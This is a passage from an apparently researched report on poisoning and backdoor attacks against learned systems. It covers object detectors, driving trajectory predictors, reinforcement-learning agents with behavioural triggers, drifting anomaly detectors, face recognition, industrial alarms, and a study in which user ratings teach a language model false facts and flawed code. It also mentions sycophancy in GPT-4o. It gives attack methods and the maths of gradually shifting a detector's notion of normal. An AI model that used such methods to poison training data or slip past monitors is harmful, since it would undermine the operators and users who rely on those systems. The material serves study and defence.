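With 20% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The highest success rate, 52.2%, required poisoning 40% of the data, which lowered the F1 score from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop that any routine test would reveal.

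Even these figures may overstate the patch's effect. The poisoned detectors also classified many vehicles in clean images as "military truck", often at a rate similar to or higher than that in patched images. The size of the patch made no consistent difference either. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors. A detector trained on hundreds of cars and tanks labelled "military truck" will confuse the classes with or without a patch, so the result is closer to a general loss of accuracy than to a backdoor.

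The researchers describe an adversary who fixes patches to buildings or vehicles that the defender is likely to record. In the experiment, though, they pasted the patches into the corner of finished image files, not on a vehicle, and also changed the labels. They say that nobody yet knows whether real patches would have the same effect. The Chicago result with pasted sunglasses is mildly encouraging for an attacker as regards the pasting, but not the labels, because an annotator who sees a tank with a coloured square on it will normally still write "tank".

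AutoDetect, the program that looks for patches, uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The team trained it on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange textures badly. The program measures the rebuilding error in every small square of an image and compares the largest error with those from a set of images known to be clean. For MilCivVeh, that set contained only 99 images, few enough for a person to check by hand.

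On the military images, AutoDetect achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patched image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of patches caught and the number of false alarms both depend on the threshold the operator sets, so an AUROC of 0.941 does not mean that the program catches 94% of patches. In the test, half the images had patches. If an operator instead had 100 patched images among 10,000, and chose a threshold that caught 90 of them while flagging 5% of the clean images, the program would flag 585 images, of which 495 would be clean.

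AutoDetect worked best on patches at least 25 pixels wide and could barely detect those 10 or 15 pixels wide. It was worse at detecting a picture of a banana than a high-contrast checkerboard. An ordinary object used as a trigger, such as a bandana or a painted stripe, would probably be harder still to detect, because the program searches for things that look out of place in photographs.

### Manoeuvres on the road

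A trigger can also be another vehicle's manoeuvre. A self-driving car's trajectory predictor uses the recent positions of nearby vehicles to estimate where each will go next. In its training data, the correct answer is the path each vehicle then took.

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, poisoned trajectory predictors using recordings from two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse. In each poisoned example, they slightly altered the past path of the car closest to the self-driving car and gave it a false future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. A sudden turn off a straight road would look wrong to anyone who checked the data, so they also bent the lanes on the stored map until the false path seemed to follow the road.

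The researchers counted an attack as successful if it pushed the prediction more than 1 metre further from the truth, since a deviation of that size can take a car out of its lane. They counted a clean prediction as unharmed if its error grew by less than 0.5 metres. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, 74% to 91% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the predictor and the model used to design the poison, and 73% to 95% of the clean predictions were unharmed. HiVT, the most accurate of the predictors on Argoverse, was also the most vulnerable, with a 91% attack success rate. When four nearby cars all performed altered manoeuvres, the success rate against HiVT rose to 98%, but only 71% of its clean predictions were unharmed. A defence that limits unusually strong training signals and adds noise to them reduced the success rate of the one-car attack by about 3 percentage points against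 HiVT and about 5 against the other predictor tested.

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) compared several manoeuvres as triggers on the nuScenes dataset, using a predictor with a normal average error of 3.5 metres. A car's position alone, about 25 metres ahead or behind, was a poor trigger. Ordinary cars are often in those places without the false outcome following, so the model received contradictory examples and its error on clean data rose. Braking alone, at a random position, was also hard to learn.

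The combination worked much better. When the trigger was a car braking behind the vehicle whose path the model was predicting, a 5% poisoning rate raised the average error from 3.5 to 6.7 metres with the trigger present, and by less than a metre with it absent. A car braking behind should have almost no influence on the vehicle in front, so the model had learned to rely on an irrelevant cue. Rare patterns made the best triggers in these experiments, which fits the sum at the start of this section.

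Messaoud and colleagues also suggest a practical check. They sorted the recorded futures into groups of similar paths and calculated that an inspector would need to view fewer than 200 of the 9,041 to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one planted outcome, even with 5% of the data poisoned. This assumes that the inspector recognises a planted outcome on sight, which is doubtful if the outcome is a car slowing down.

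Both teams edited stored recordings, which an append-only attacker cannot do. But trajectory data has a weakness that photographs lack, because the label records what a vehicle does next on the road. If one driver brakes behind another and the driver in front then turns off, the recording is true and nobody has to falsify a label. Neither team tested staged driving of this kind. Poisoning 5% of a training set the size of nuScenes, which has 32,186 examples, would take about 1,600 staged examples, although one drive could supply several.

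More recent work has moved from prediction to control. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, trained simulated cars to respond to coordinated traffic. In one example, the victim swerves left when two cars overtake it at the same moment. At first a single overtaking car also triggered the swerve, because the two scenes were so similar to the model. The researchers fixed this by adding training examples that nearly matched the trigger but in which the victim drove normally. Someone staging the behaviour on real roads would need such counter-examples too, or ordinary traffic would soon activate the backdoor and draw attention to it. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker is a malicious annotation company that can change both the recorded actions and the rewards.

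*BadDreamer* (2026) targets a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into four frames and left the next four unedited. The model learned to erase such riders from its predictions. The later frames are genuine, but their pairing with the edited frames is false. Creating this pairing requires editing, since real riders do not vanish from one frame to the next.

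### Opponents who teach by losing

Reinforcement learning trains a model, usually called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding good results. When two agents compete, each observes the other's moves, so a move can serve as a trigger. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in four simulated contests, including a race to a finishing line and a form of sumo wrestling. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a moment.

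To build the backdoor, the researchers first trained an agent to lose as quickly as possible. They then recorded games in which a normal agent played to win, and others in which the opponent paused and the losing agent took over. A new agent learned to imitate both sets of recordings. It needed some memory because the pause ended long before the game did. When the opponent paused, the new agent's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, with the largest drop, from 47% to 10%, in the race between two-legged figures. Without the pause, it played about as well as a normal agent in three of the four contests, but in sumo it won 28% of games against a normal agent's 36%. Further training on normal games recovered 7 to 15 points in three contests and made the fourth slightly worse.

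Wang and colleagues assumed a dishonest developer who controls the whole training process. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is only a sparring partner, supplied ready-made to somebody who is training an agent, and it can only make legal moves. It usually plays to win, but occasionally it stays inactive for four steps as a trigger. If the learner happens to respond with the moves the attacker wants, the attacker starts losing on purpose. The learner then learns to respond to the pause with those moves, because they earned real points in training. After training, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it.

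When the chance of starting the trigger was 3%, success rates ranged from 31% to 48% in the Atari game Pong, from 53% to 84% in Surround, and from 34% to 91% in Boxing. Agents with longer memories were more vulnerable because they could connect the response with points that arrived later. The 91% in Boxing was close to the 94% that the BackdooRL method achieved with full control over training. In one Surround test, another 128,000 steps of training against honest players reduced the success rate only from 83% to 70%.

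This is an almost pure case of staged behaviour. The attacker changes no stored data, label or reward, and every record of the games is accurate. It also suggests that operators cannot rely on outcomes as labels when an opponent can decide them. For instance, if a patrol robot learned from whether intruders retreated, they could retreat on purpose whenever it made a certain mistake.

The conditions still favoured the attacker, because a learner in an Atari game plays the same partner a huge number of times, and the partner can see each response and reward it at once. The attack also sometimes showed in the agent's scores. In one version of Pong, the agent's average score against an honest opponent fell from 18.9 to 15.3 with the trigger chance at 3%, and to 12.2 at 5%. Liu and colleagues argue that a trainer would struggle to tell such results from normal variation between training runs,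 which is plausible if the trainer has no clean agent to compare with.

Later work extends behavioural triggers to teams. In *BLAST* (2025), one player in a cooperative game moves a unit in a short pattern, and a single backdoored teammate then acts to make the whole team lose. Several defences from 2026 monitor the agent for backdoors while it is in use. Two of them, *BehaviorGuard* (2026) and *PolicyGuard* (2026), cover triggers made of actions as well as altered inputs. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) explains that testing before release is not enough because the backdoor stays dormant until an opponent performs a particular sequence of actions, and opponents in a standard evaluation have no reason to do so.

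## Repeated behaviour that shifts what a system treats as normal

A backdoor works best when its trigger is rare, but some attackers can gain more from repetition, because a system that learns from recent data may stop reporting something it has recorded often enough. The usual target is an anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary data looks like and raises an alarm when an observation differs from it by more than some limit. Many anomaly detectors need no labels and learn from the observations they accept as normal. To shift the limit, an attacker only has to keep repeating behaviour that falls just inside it.

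Human observers get used to things in a similar way, and armies have exploited this in wartime.

### Radar jamming in the Channel, 1942

On the night of 11 February 1942, the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* left Brest, in western France, to return to Germany through the English Channel. They would pass Dover in daylight, in view of British coastal radar. Jamming the radar with radio noise could hide them, but a sudden burst would have alerted the British. Byford, in *‘Executive Fuller!’*, a Royal Air Force study of the operation, writes that General Martini, the Luftwaffe's director of communications, therefore gradually lengthened and strengthened the jamming over two weeks. British operators became used to it, and watch officers who voiced suspicion gained a reputation as "scaremongers".

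Other histories agree that the noise was familiar by then but differ on how it became familiar. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* also describes a gradual increase, but over three days. In *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of the British official naval history, Stephen Roskill describes jamming that had come and gone for some weeks. When it resumed at about 9:20 a.m. on the 12th, nobody thought it very important until it became continuous an hour later. Byford's account of Martini's method relies on a book from 1975, so the steady two-week rise is less certain than the operators' habituation. Irregular bursts could also have taught them to ignore the noise.

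The jamming also did not hide the ships completely. According to the RAF, a new type of radar on the cliffs above Dover had a solid plot of them, but the British first took the plot for air-sea rescue aircraft. Byford also blames failed radar sets on patrol aircraft, a plan so secret that many aircrews had never heard of it, and the expectation that the Germans would pass Dover in the dark. The order to attack came more than twelve hours after the ships left harbour.

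### Exercises on the Suez Canal, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Egypt had moved its forces up to the Suez Canal during its annual autumn manoeuvres, which it had announced far in advance and scheduled to end on 7 October. Gawrych writes in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that units went to the sand rampart beside the canal, trained there and withdrew, leaving some soldiers hidden behind it.

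Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that military intelligence had explained a deployment of unprecedented size as an exercise like those Egypt had held before. American analysts made the same mistake in a CIA bulletin issued shortly before the attack and quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). They acknowledged that the Egyptian activity might be larger and more realistic than previous exercises, but did not consider it preparation for an offensive.

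The analysts had noticed the difference but explained it away. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) recounts that a US review after the war called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". The Agranat Commission put much of the blame on a fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel. Gawrych also warns that Egyptian accounts emphasise clever deception, although Israeli overconfidence was a major reason the surprise succeeded.

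In May 1973, similar Arab activity led the Israeli government to mobilise some reservists at great cost, although military intelligence considered war very unlikely. No war came, and when military intelligence gave the same assessment that autumn, senior commanders rarely questioned it. Earlier exercises had changed what the observers regarded as normal, which corresponds to moving the centre of an anomaly detector's normal range. The false alarm made them want stronger evidence before they acted, which corresponds to widening that range.

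### A detector that moves with its data

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse a simple detector in which only the centre moves. It represents each observation as a point. For a road in the invented border region, a point might combine the number of vehicles that pass in ten minutes with their average speed. The detector keeps a centre $c$, the average of its training points, and accepts a new point $x$ if it lies within a fixed radius $r$:

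$$\lVert x-c\rVert\le r$$

Anything outside this circle sets off an alarm. After accepting a point, the detector moves its centre slightly towards it:

$$c'=c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c)$$

Here $n$ is the effective number of points in the detector's memory. The update has the same effect as storing $n$ points, removing one that lies exactly at their average, and adding $x$.

Kloft and Laskov consider an append-only attacker who also knows the algorithm, the training data and the current centre. This is a strong assumption, but they point out that someone who can watch the same network traffic as the detector can estimate the centre fairly well.

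Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a target far outside the circle, such as a large convoy. Sending the convoy at once would only cause an alarm. The attacker does better to send a point on the edge of the circle, in the direction of the target. That point lies a distance $r$ from the centre, so the update moves the centre by $r/n$. The circle moves with it, which lets the attacker place the next point a little further out. After $i$ such points, the centre has moved

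$$D=\frac{i}{n}$$

radii. With $n=1{,}000$, moving it five radii takes 5,000 points, after which the detector will accept a target six radii from the original centre. Kloft and Laskov prove that no other sequence of accepted points would get there faster.

A detector that remembers everything is harder to move, because each new point makes up a smaller share of the total. If it starts with $n$ points, the $i$-th attack point moves the centre by only $r/(n+i)$. Adding up these steps gives

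$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\approx\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad i\approx n\,(e^{D}-1)$$

Nelson and Joseph first studied this case in 2006 and found that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. The table compares the number of attack points needed in each case when $n$ starts at 1,000 and the attacker supplies all the new data.

| Distance the centre moves | $n$ stays at 1,000 | Detector remembers everything |
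|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,413 |

If each point were a ten-minute count, moving the centre five radii would take about five weeks with constant $n$ and 2.8 years with unlimited memory. For a target just outside the circle, the centre has to move 0.18 radii, which takes only about 10% more points with unlimited memory than with constant $n$.

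An attacker who doesn't know exactly where the edge is must leave a safety margin. If each point lies only half a radius from the centre, the five-radius move takes 10,000 points with constant $n$. With unlimited memory, it takes $n(e^{2D}-1)$, or about 22 million. The attacker's uncertainty about the detector therefore protects a system with a long memory much better than one with a short memory.

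### The price of forgetting

Unlimited memory is not an easy defence, because the world changes. A new bypass, for example, might permanently shift the true average traffic on a road by a small fraction of a radius. With $n$ fixed at 1,000, each ordinary point closes on average a thousandth of the remaining gap between the detector's average and the true one. With ten-minute counts, the detector closes 63% of the gap in about a week and 95% in about three weeks.

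A detector that had remembered every count for two years would need another 3.4 years to close 63% of the same gap, and 38 years to close 95%. Meanwhile, it would judge new traffic largely by the old pattern. Kloft and Laskov likewise object that unlimited memory defeats the purpose of a detector that keeps learning.

The update rule treats a point the same whether it comes from drift or an attacker. Doubling a constant $n$ therefore doubles both the number of points the attacker needs and the time the detector takes to adapt to a legitimate change. A large but limited $n$ is a compromise, and the right size depends on how fast legitimate traffic changes.

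An attacker can still move the centre at a steady rate if the detector deletes its oldest point or a random one. Kloft and Laskov also tried deleting the stored point most similar to the new one, which should preserve more variety. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 attack points, the centre still moved steadily, and it moved faster when each point contained more measurements. With many measurements, this rule was even less secure than the simple update.

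### How far a limited share of the data can move the centre

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a public road, ordinary drivers keep adding points near the old centre and pull it back. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the new points, and suppose that the honest points still average out at the original centre. When the detector's centre has moved $D$ radii, an attack point lies one radius ahead of it and an average honest point lies $D$ radii behind. The next point therefore changes $D$, on average, by

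$$\frac{\nu\cdot 1-(1-\nu)\,D}{n}$$

The forces balance when this is zero:

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The furthest an attacker can move the centre, measured in radii, equals the number of attack points per honest point. The limit is 0.11 radii if the attacker supplies 10% of the data, and one radius at 50%. Moving the centre five radii would take five attack points for every honest one, or 83% of the data.

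The length of the detector's memory has dropped out of the limit, although it still affects how quickly the centre gets there. Kloft and Laskov's theorem gives the expected displacement after $i$ points of both kinds:

$$E(D_i)=\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The bracket rises from 0 towards 1, which confirms the limit. With $n=1{,}000$ and a 10% share, the centre moves about 0.07 radii in the first 1,000 points. After 5,000 points it has almost reached 0.11 radii, and further effort gains the attacker almost nothing. An attacker with full control would have moved it five radii over the same 5,000 points.

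This result assumes that the honest data stays where it was. If honest traffic drifts towards the target, the centre will follow it without any effort from the attacker. The theorem also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest point, however far the circle has moved, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". In a real detector, honest points on the side away from the target would begin to fall outside the circle. The detector would reject them, so they would no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data would rise.

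The one-radius limit at a 50% share is unreliable. Once the centre has moved a full radius, the original centre lies on the edge of the circle. If the honest points are spread symmetrically around the original centre, at least half of them are outside the circle. The attacker could then move the centre further than the formula predicts, though an operator would probably notice alarms for half of the ordinary traffic.

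Kloft and Laskov's more realistic model uses those alarms. The detector learns only from points inside the current circle, and if the share of honest points it rejects exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator restores a safe version and suspends updates. If honest data is symmetric around the original centre, the expected displacement is then at most

$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

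With a 10% share and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.117 radii, only slightly above the 0.111 of the simpler formula. The operator needs data known to be harmless to measure the false-alarm rate. Real drift would also raise that rate and could stop the updates just when the detector needs them.

### A test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They used a standard security-testing toolkit to generate 69 malicious requests of 20 types. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained, and the researchers set its radius so it would wrongly reject about one ordinary request in a thousand.

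In the test with full control, the detector began with 250 ordinary requests. Each time it added a new request, it discarded the most similar stored one. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of that original number, or about 88 requests, before the detector accepted the chosen malicious request.

The centre moved at about half the speed the simple $i/n$ formula predicts. One reason is that the mathematically ideal point may not correspond to any valid request. The researchers approximated it by combining pieces of real requests, which made some of the resulting requests conspicuously long. Someone staging behaviour on a road would have a similar difficulty, because a driver cannot freely combine speed, vehicle size and heat signature.

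The researchers calculated the share of traffic that an attacker with limited control would need for each of the 20 attack types, using a detector trained on 1,000 requests. The malicious requests lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the edge of what the detector treated as normal, so the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. The researchers then simulated the hardest case, an attack on Microsoft's web server software, which the formula predicted would need 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

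The close match supports the formula for this detector, but the test used only one site's traffic and a single malicious request. The 5,000 points in the worked example may also be too reassuring, because the malicious requests here already resembled ordinary ones so closely that the attacker had to move the centre less than a fifth of a radius. At that distance, remembering all past data would have added little protection.

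### Whose behaviour fills the record

Kloft and Laskov argue that buying even 5% of the traffic on a highly visible website could cost an attacker more than the attack is worth. By the same reasoning, busy roads are harder to poison than quiet ones. If a detector treats each vehicle as one point, moving the detector's centre by 0.18 radii would take roughly 1,800 staged trips a day on a road with 10,000 honest ones, but only two a night on a farm track with ten. Training a separate detector for each quiet place gives an attacker a much larger share of the data than training one detector on many places, although the combined detector may miss what is unusual for one track.

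Honest traffic offers no protection if the detector monitors only one opponent. Egypt decided the size and timing of every exercise that Israeli analysts used for comparison. An army likewise supplies all the data for a detector trained only on its movements, so $\nu$ is 1 and the limit disappears. Capping each source's share of the data would not help either, because there is only one source.

The army still has to pay for its staged movements and keep them up for as long as the detector's memory requires, but many of them may cost nothing extra because armies have to train anyway. The model also has only one centre and a fixed radius, so it is much simpler than the industrial and biometric systems on which researchers have tried gradual poisoning.

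## Experiments on systems that update themselves

Researchers have tried to poison systems through their normal inputs, using camera pictures for face recognition, sensor readings for industrial alarms and user ratings for language models. They worked with stored or simulated data and did not attack any system in service. The results therefore show more about how the models respond to poisoned input than about how hard it would be to supply that input in practice.

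### Adding a second face to a template

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, studied face recognition that keeps adding pictures to its stored template. A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and a simpler rule measures how far that list is from the lists for the owner's enrolment pictures. If the distance is small enough, the device unlocks and may store the new picture. Apple's Face ID can store a new picture after a successful match, or after a failed one if the user promptly enters the right passcode.

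The attacker wants the template to accept the attacker's face as well as the owner's. Lovisotto and colleagues call this a backdoor, and the attacker's face is its trigger. The attacker can stand in front of the camera and has one photograph of the owner, but cannot see or edit the stored pictures. The attacker first uses evasion, wearing glasses with coloured frames that make the network confuse the two people, to get a picture accepted. Each accepted picture then shifts the template a little towards the attacker, until the device unlocks for the attacker without the glasses.

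The researchers modelled a physical attack but ran it entirely on a computer. They formed 1,000 attacker–victim pairs from VGGFace2, a public collection of photographs, and drew the frames onto the attackers' pictures digitally, whereas the Chicago volunteers had worn their sunglasses. To keep the designs realistic, the researchers favoured smooth patterns and printable colours, and looked for frames that worked across many photographs of the same person. Others had already fooled face recognition with real printed frames, but poisoning needs finer control because each picture must be close enough to the template for the system to accept it and different enough to shift the template.

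Each template began with ten pictures. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the success rates across three networks when the attacker knew the network and the matching rule. The totals include attempts that the system rejected.

| What the system compares a new face with | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
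|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The nearest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A boundary learned around the stored pictures | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The nearest-picture rule is the easiest to poison because the system will accept anything close to any one picture in the template. Adding a single picture therefore makes the system accept anything close to that picture, whereas it moves the average of ten others only slightly. Giving recent pictures more weight made the average much easier to move, and the success rate after three attempts rose to between 55% and 86%. A short memory has the same drawback in the centroid model. In every version, at least 71% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts.

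These conditions favoured the attacker, because only the attacker's pictures joined the template after enrolment. A real owner may unlock a phone many times a day, and those pictures would pull the average back towards the owner. The owner's pictures would not help much under the nearest-picture rule, because the attacker's pictures would stay in the template however many others were added.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network from the one in the device. The success rate within ten attempts then averaged about 15%, ranging from 5% to 30% depending on the networks and the matching rule. Most failures happened because the glasses never produced a picture the system would accept. The 15% may be an overestimate, since the researchers used the target system itself to estimate which pictures it was likely to accept.

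The owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because the system rarely began rejecting them more often. In earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, the system started from five pictures and discarded old ones, and after ten injections it rejected the owner more than 90% of the time. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which suspends updates when false alarms rise, would have caught the earlier attack but probably not this one.

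Lovisotto and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates. An attacker has to keep pulling the template towards one particular face, while an owner's pictures usually vary in several ways at once. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between the template's centre and two successive new pictures. The detector calculates

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_2\rVert}$$

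which is 1 if both pictures pull in exactly the same direction and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. If the value is too high, the system removes the suspect pictures from the template.

The researchers tested the detector against more than 1.1 million genuine updates. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misses malicious updates as often as it flags genuine ones, was about 7% for most changes in the owner's appearance and up to 14% for glasses. When an owner starts wearing sunglasses, every new picture shifts in the same direction, so the change resembles an attack. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's pictures without glasses.

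The detector achieved that success rate against attackers who made no effort to vary the direction of their updates and whose pictures arrived one after another. On a phone in daily use, the owner's pictures would come between the attacker's, and a detector that compares only neighbouring updates could miss the pattern. The attack's success rates are dated, because they come from networks of the 2010s that used ordinary photographs, whereas Face ID also measures depth with infrared light.

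### A water plant that seemed to resist

Waterworks, factories and power stations use industrial control systems, in which small computers read sensors and operate pumps and valves. An anomaly detector can check whether the readings are consistent with one another. Operators often retrain the detector on recent readings to keep up with drift, which gives an attacker a chance to introduce false readings gradually.

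Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested this on a detector that, like AutoDetect, used an autoencoder. The autoencoder rebuilt short stretches of sensor readings, and the detector raised an alarm if a rebuilt value differed from the actual reading by more than a threshold, usually 0.2 on a scale where a sensor's normal range was 1. Only readings that caused no alarm went into the next round of training.

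The attacker in this study could falsify a sensor's readings and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. An attacker might falsify the readings by influencing the sensor from outside, which would be physical poisoning, or by reprogramming or replacing the sensor, which goes beyond staging a scene. The plant's controller received the same false readings, so the attacker could not send it one value and the detector another.

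The researchers began with artificial signals that rose and fell in regular waves between −1 and 1. When the detector processed a long stretch of one signal at once, they could teach it to accept false readings up to 0.4 away from the true ones. Reaching 0.4 required more poisoned samples than there were original training samples. Industrial detectors usually process short, overlapping stretches. When the detector did the same, the result depended on where in the wave the false reading came. They could hide some false readings within the normal range, but not a significant rise above the signal's normal peak.

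The next experiment used data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for research. The dataset records 51 measurements and device states every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. In a typical attack, a sensor reports that a full tank is nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows.

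Ten of the attacks used false sensor readings and suited the detector. Most pushed a reading far outside its normal range, in one case to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Poisoning could not hide attacks that large, so Kravchik and Shabtai tried weaker versions, four of which initially went undetected. In three cases, adding two related measurements to the detector stopped the poisoning. The fourth attack was too small to cause an alarm even without poisoning, but when the researchers halved the detector's threshold to 0.1, poisoning could no longer hide it. With these changes, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks.

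The researchers' main explanation was that a plant's sensor readings are physically related. If water flows into a tank faster than it flows out, the level must rise. A detector that learns to accept a falling level in those conditions also learns a false relationship between level and flow, and may then raise alarms about ordinary readings. The overlap between stretches adds a similar constraint over time, because each false reading must fit the readings before and after it. Kravchik and Shabtai also suggested that their model was too small to learn an exception for the attack without disturbing its other predictions.

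### How later studies changed the verdict

In a follow-up from the same group, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, presented in March 2021, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) came to a much less reassuring conclusion. They returned to seven of the SWaT attacks, all on water-level sensors. The recordings contained the false readings but not the true ones they had replaced, so the team recreated the attacks by making the same changes to recordings of normal operation.

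When the detector examined only two readings at a time, the simpler of the team's two methods hid all seven attacks, using between 1 and 11 poisoned samples, each a long series of readings. When the detector examined stretches of 10 to 30 readings, the method still hid six of the seven, although some required more than 30 samples. With these longer stretches and a threshold of 0.1, it could not hide an attack that gradually lowered the reported water level, but at the usual threshold of 0.2 it needed only one or two poisoned samples to do so.

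The reversal has no single clear cause, because the recreated attacks and some details of the detector were new. But it weakens the argument from physics, because for two of the attacks the detector used the same four measurements that had stopped the poisoning in the first study, and this time the poisoning worked. Links between sensors can still make an attack harder, but they are not a dependable defence.

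Kravchik and colleagues still saw some natural robustness in the detectors, because many attacks took more poisoned data than there was training data. Over such a long period, an operator might notice or the plant itself might change. The team also found three ways to make poisoning harder:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** On the SWaT data it could go down to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- **Longer stretches of readings.** These reduced the detector's overall score by only 2% to 4%.
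- **Two detectors at once.** On artificial signals, an attack that took eight poisoned samples against a detector using short stretches and five against one using long stretches took 62 against both together.

These studies used fixed recordings, in which the rest of the plant cannot respond to a false reading. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) moved to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Its 20 controllers kept adjusting the plant in response to the false readings. These adjustments changed other measurements, which could reveal the attack. The poisoning could also shut the plant down before the detector had learned to accept the main attack.

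All four of the team's attacks succeeded, using between four and 11 poisoned samples. The detector raised no alarm in three of them, and in the fourth the alarms came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. But the researchers first had to build one model to predict the plant's reactions and another to predict when it would shut down. They trained the shutdown model on hundreds or thousands of simulated cases for each attack, and it would be hard to run that many on a real plant without anyone noticing.

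The attacker's knowledge of the detector also mattered. In its tests on artificial signals, the 2022 study used poison prepared for an autoencoder against a detector of a different design, a convolutional network. The poison did not hide the attack in any of the 70 combinations of settings, though it moved the second detector in the intended direction.

Few researchers have continued this work. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that poisoning of industrial detectors has been studied directly much less than evasion, and cites the 2021 and 2022 papers as the work on detectors that keep retraining. Adding a separate drift monitor may not protect these detectors. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common monitoring methods can miss drift that follows certain patterns.

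### Ratings that teach a language model

Chatbot users can often rate answers with a thumbs up or down. Some developers periodically use these ratings for preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give answers like those people approved of. A user who rates answers to change the next version is staging behaviour, although the system records text and clicks instead of a physical scene.

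*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could teach a model something false. The attacker chose the prompts and the ratings but could not write the model's answers. The prompts therefore had to lead the model to give the false answer some of the time, so that the attacker could reward it, but not always, because the reward would then change little.

The researchers simulated a log of 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker, and used it to tune Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then asked the tuned model about the same subjects without the manipulative part of the prompts.

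| What the attacker tried to teach | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | False answer rose from 5% to 51–65% | Model kept its original answer |
| False financial news | False answer rose from 34% to 81% | Model kept its original answer |
| Code with a security flaw | Model chose flawed code 53% of the time | Flaw appeared in 60% of answers |

The multiple-choice results probably exaggerate the danger of false facts, because the model only had to choose a false statement it was shown. When the model had to write its own answer, the false claims disappeared even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. They reached 16% of answers only when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier to poison because the model already knew how to write both the safe and the flawed version, so the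 attacker only had to change which one it preferred.

In the multiple-choice tests, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's ratings all favouring the same answer, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do not counteract them. They also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their proportion when a language model learned from text.

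General ability hardly changed, so an ordinary test of the new version would not have exposed the attack. The figures above come from a training method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With another common method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was only about 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, but judging by these figures, the choice of method could remove much of the risk.

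Commercial models in 2026 are far more capable than Zephyr, and their developers may filter ratings in ways that outsiders cannot see, so the experiment does not show that a single user could change one of them. It also did not test whether 100 ratings would still work among millions. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy in GPT-4o as a sign that learning from users can have unwanted effects even when nobody intends them.

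### Why some systems were easier to move

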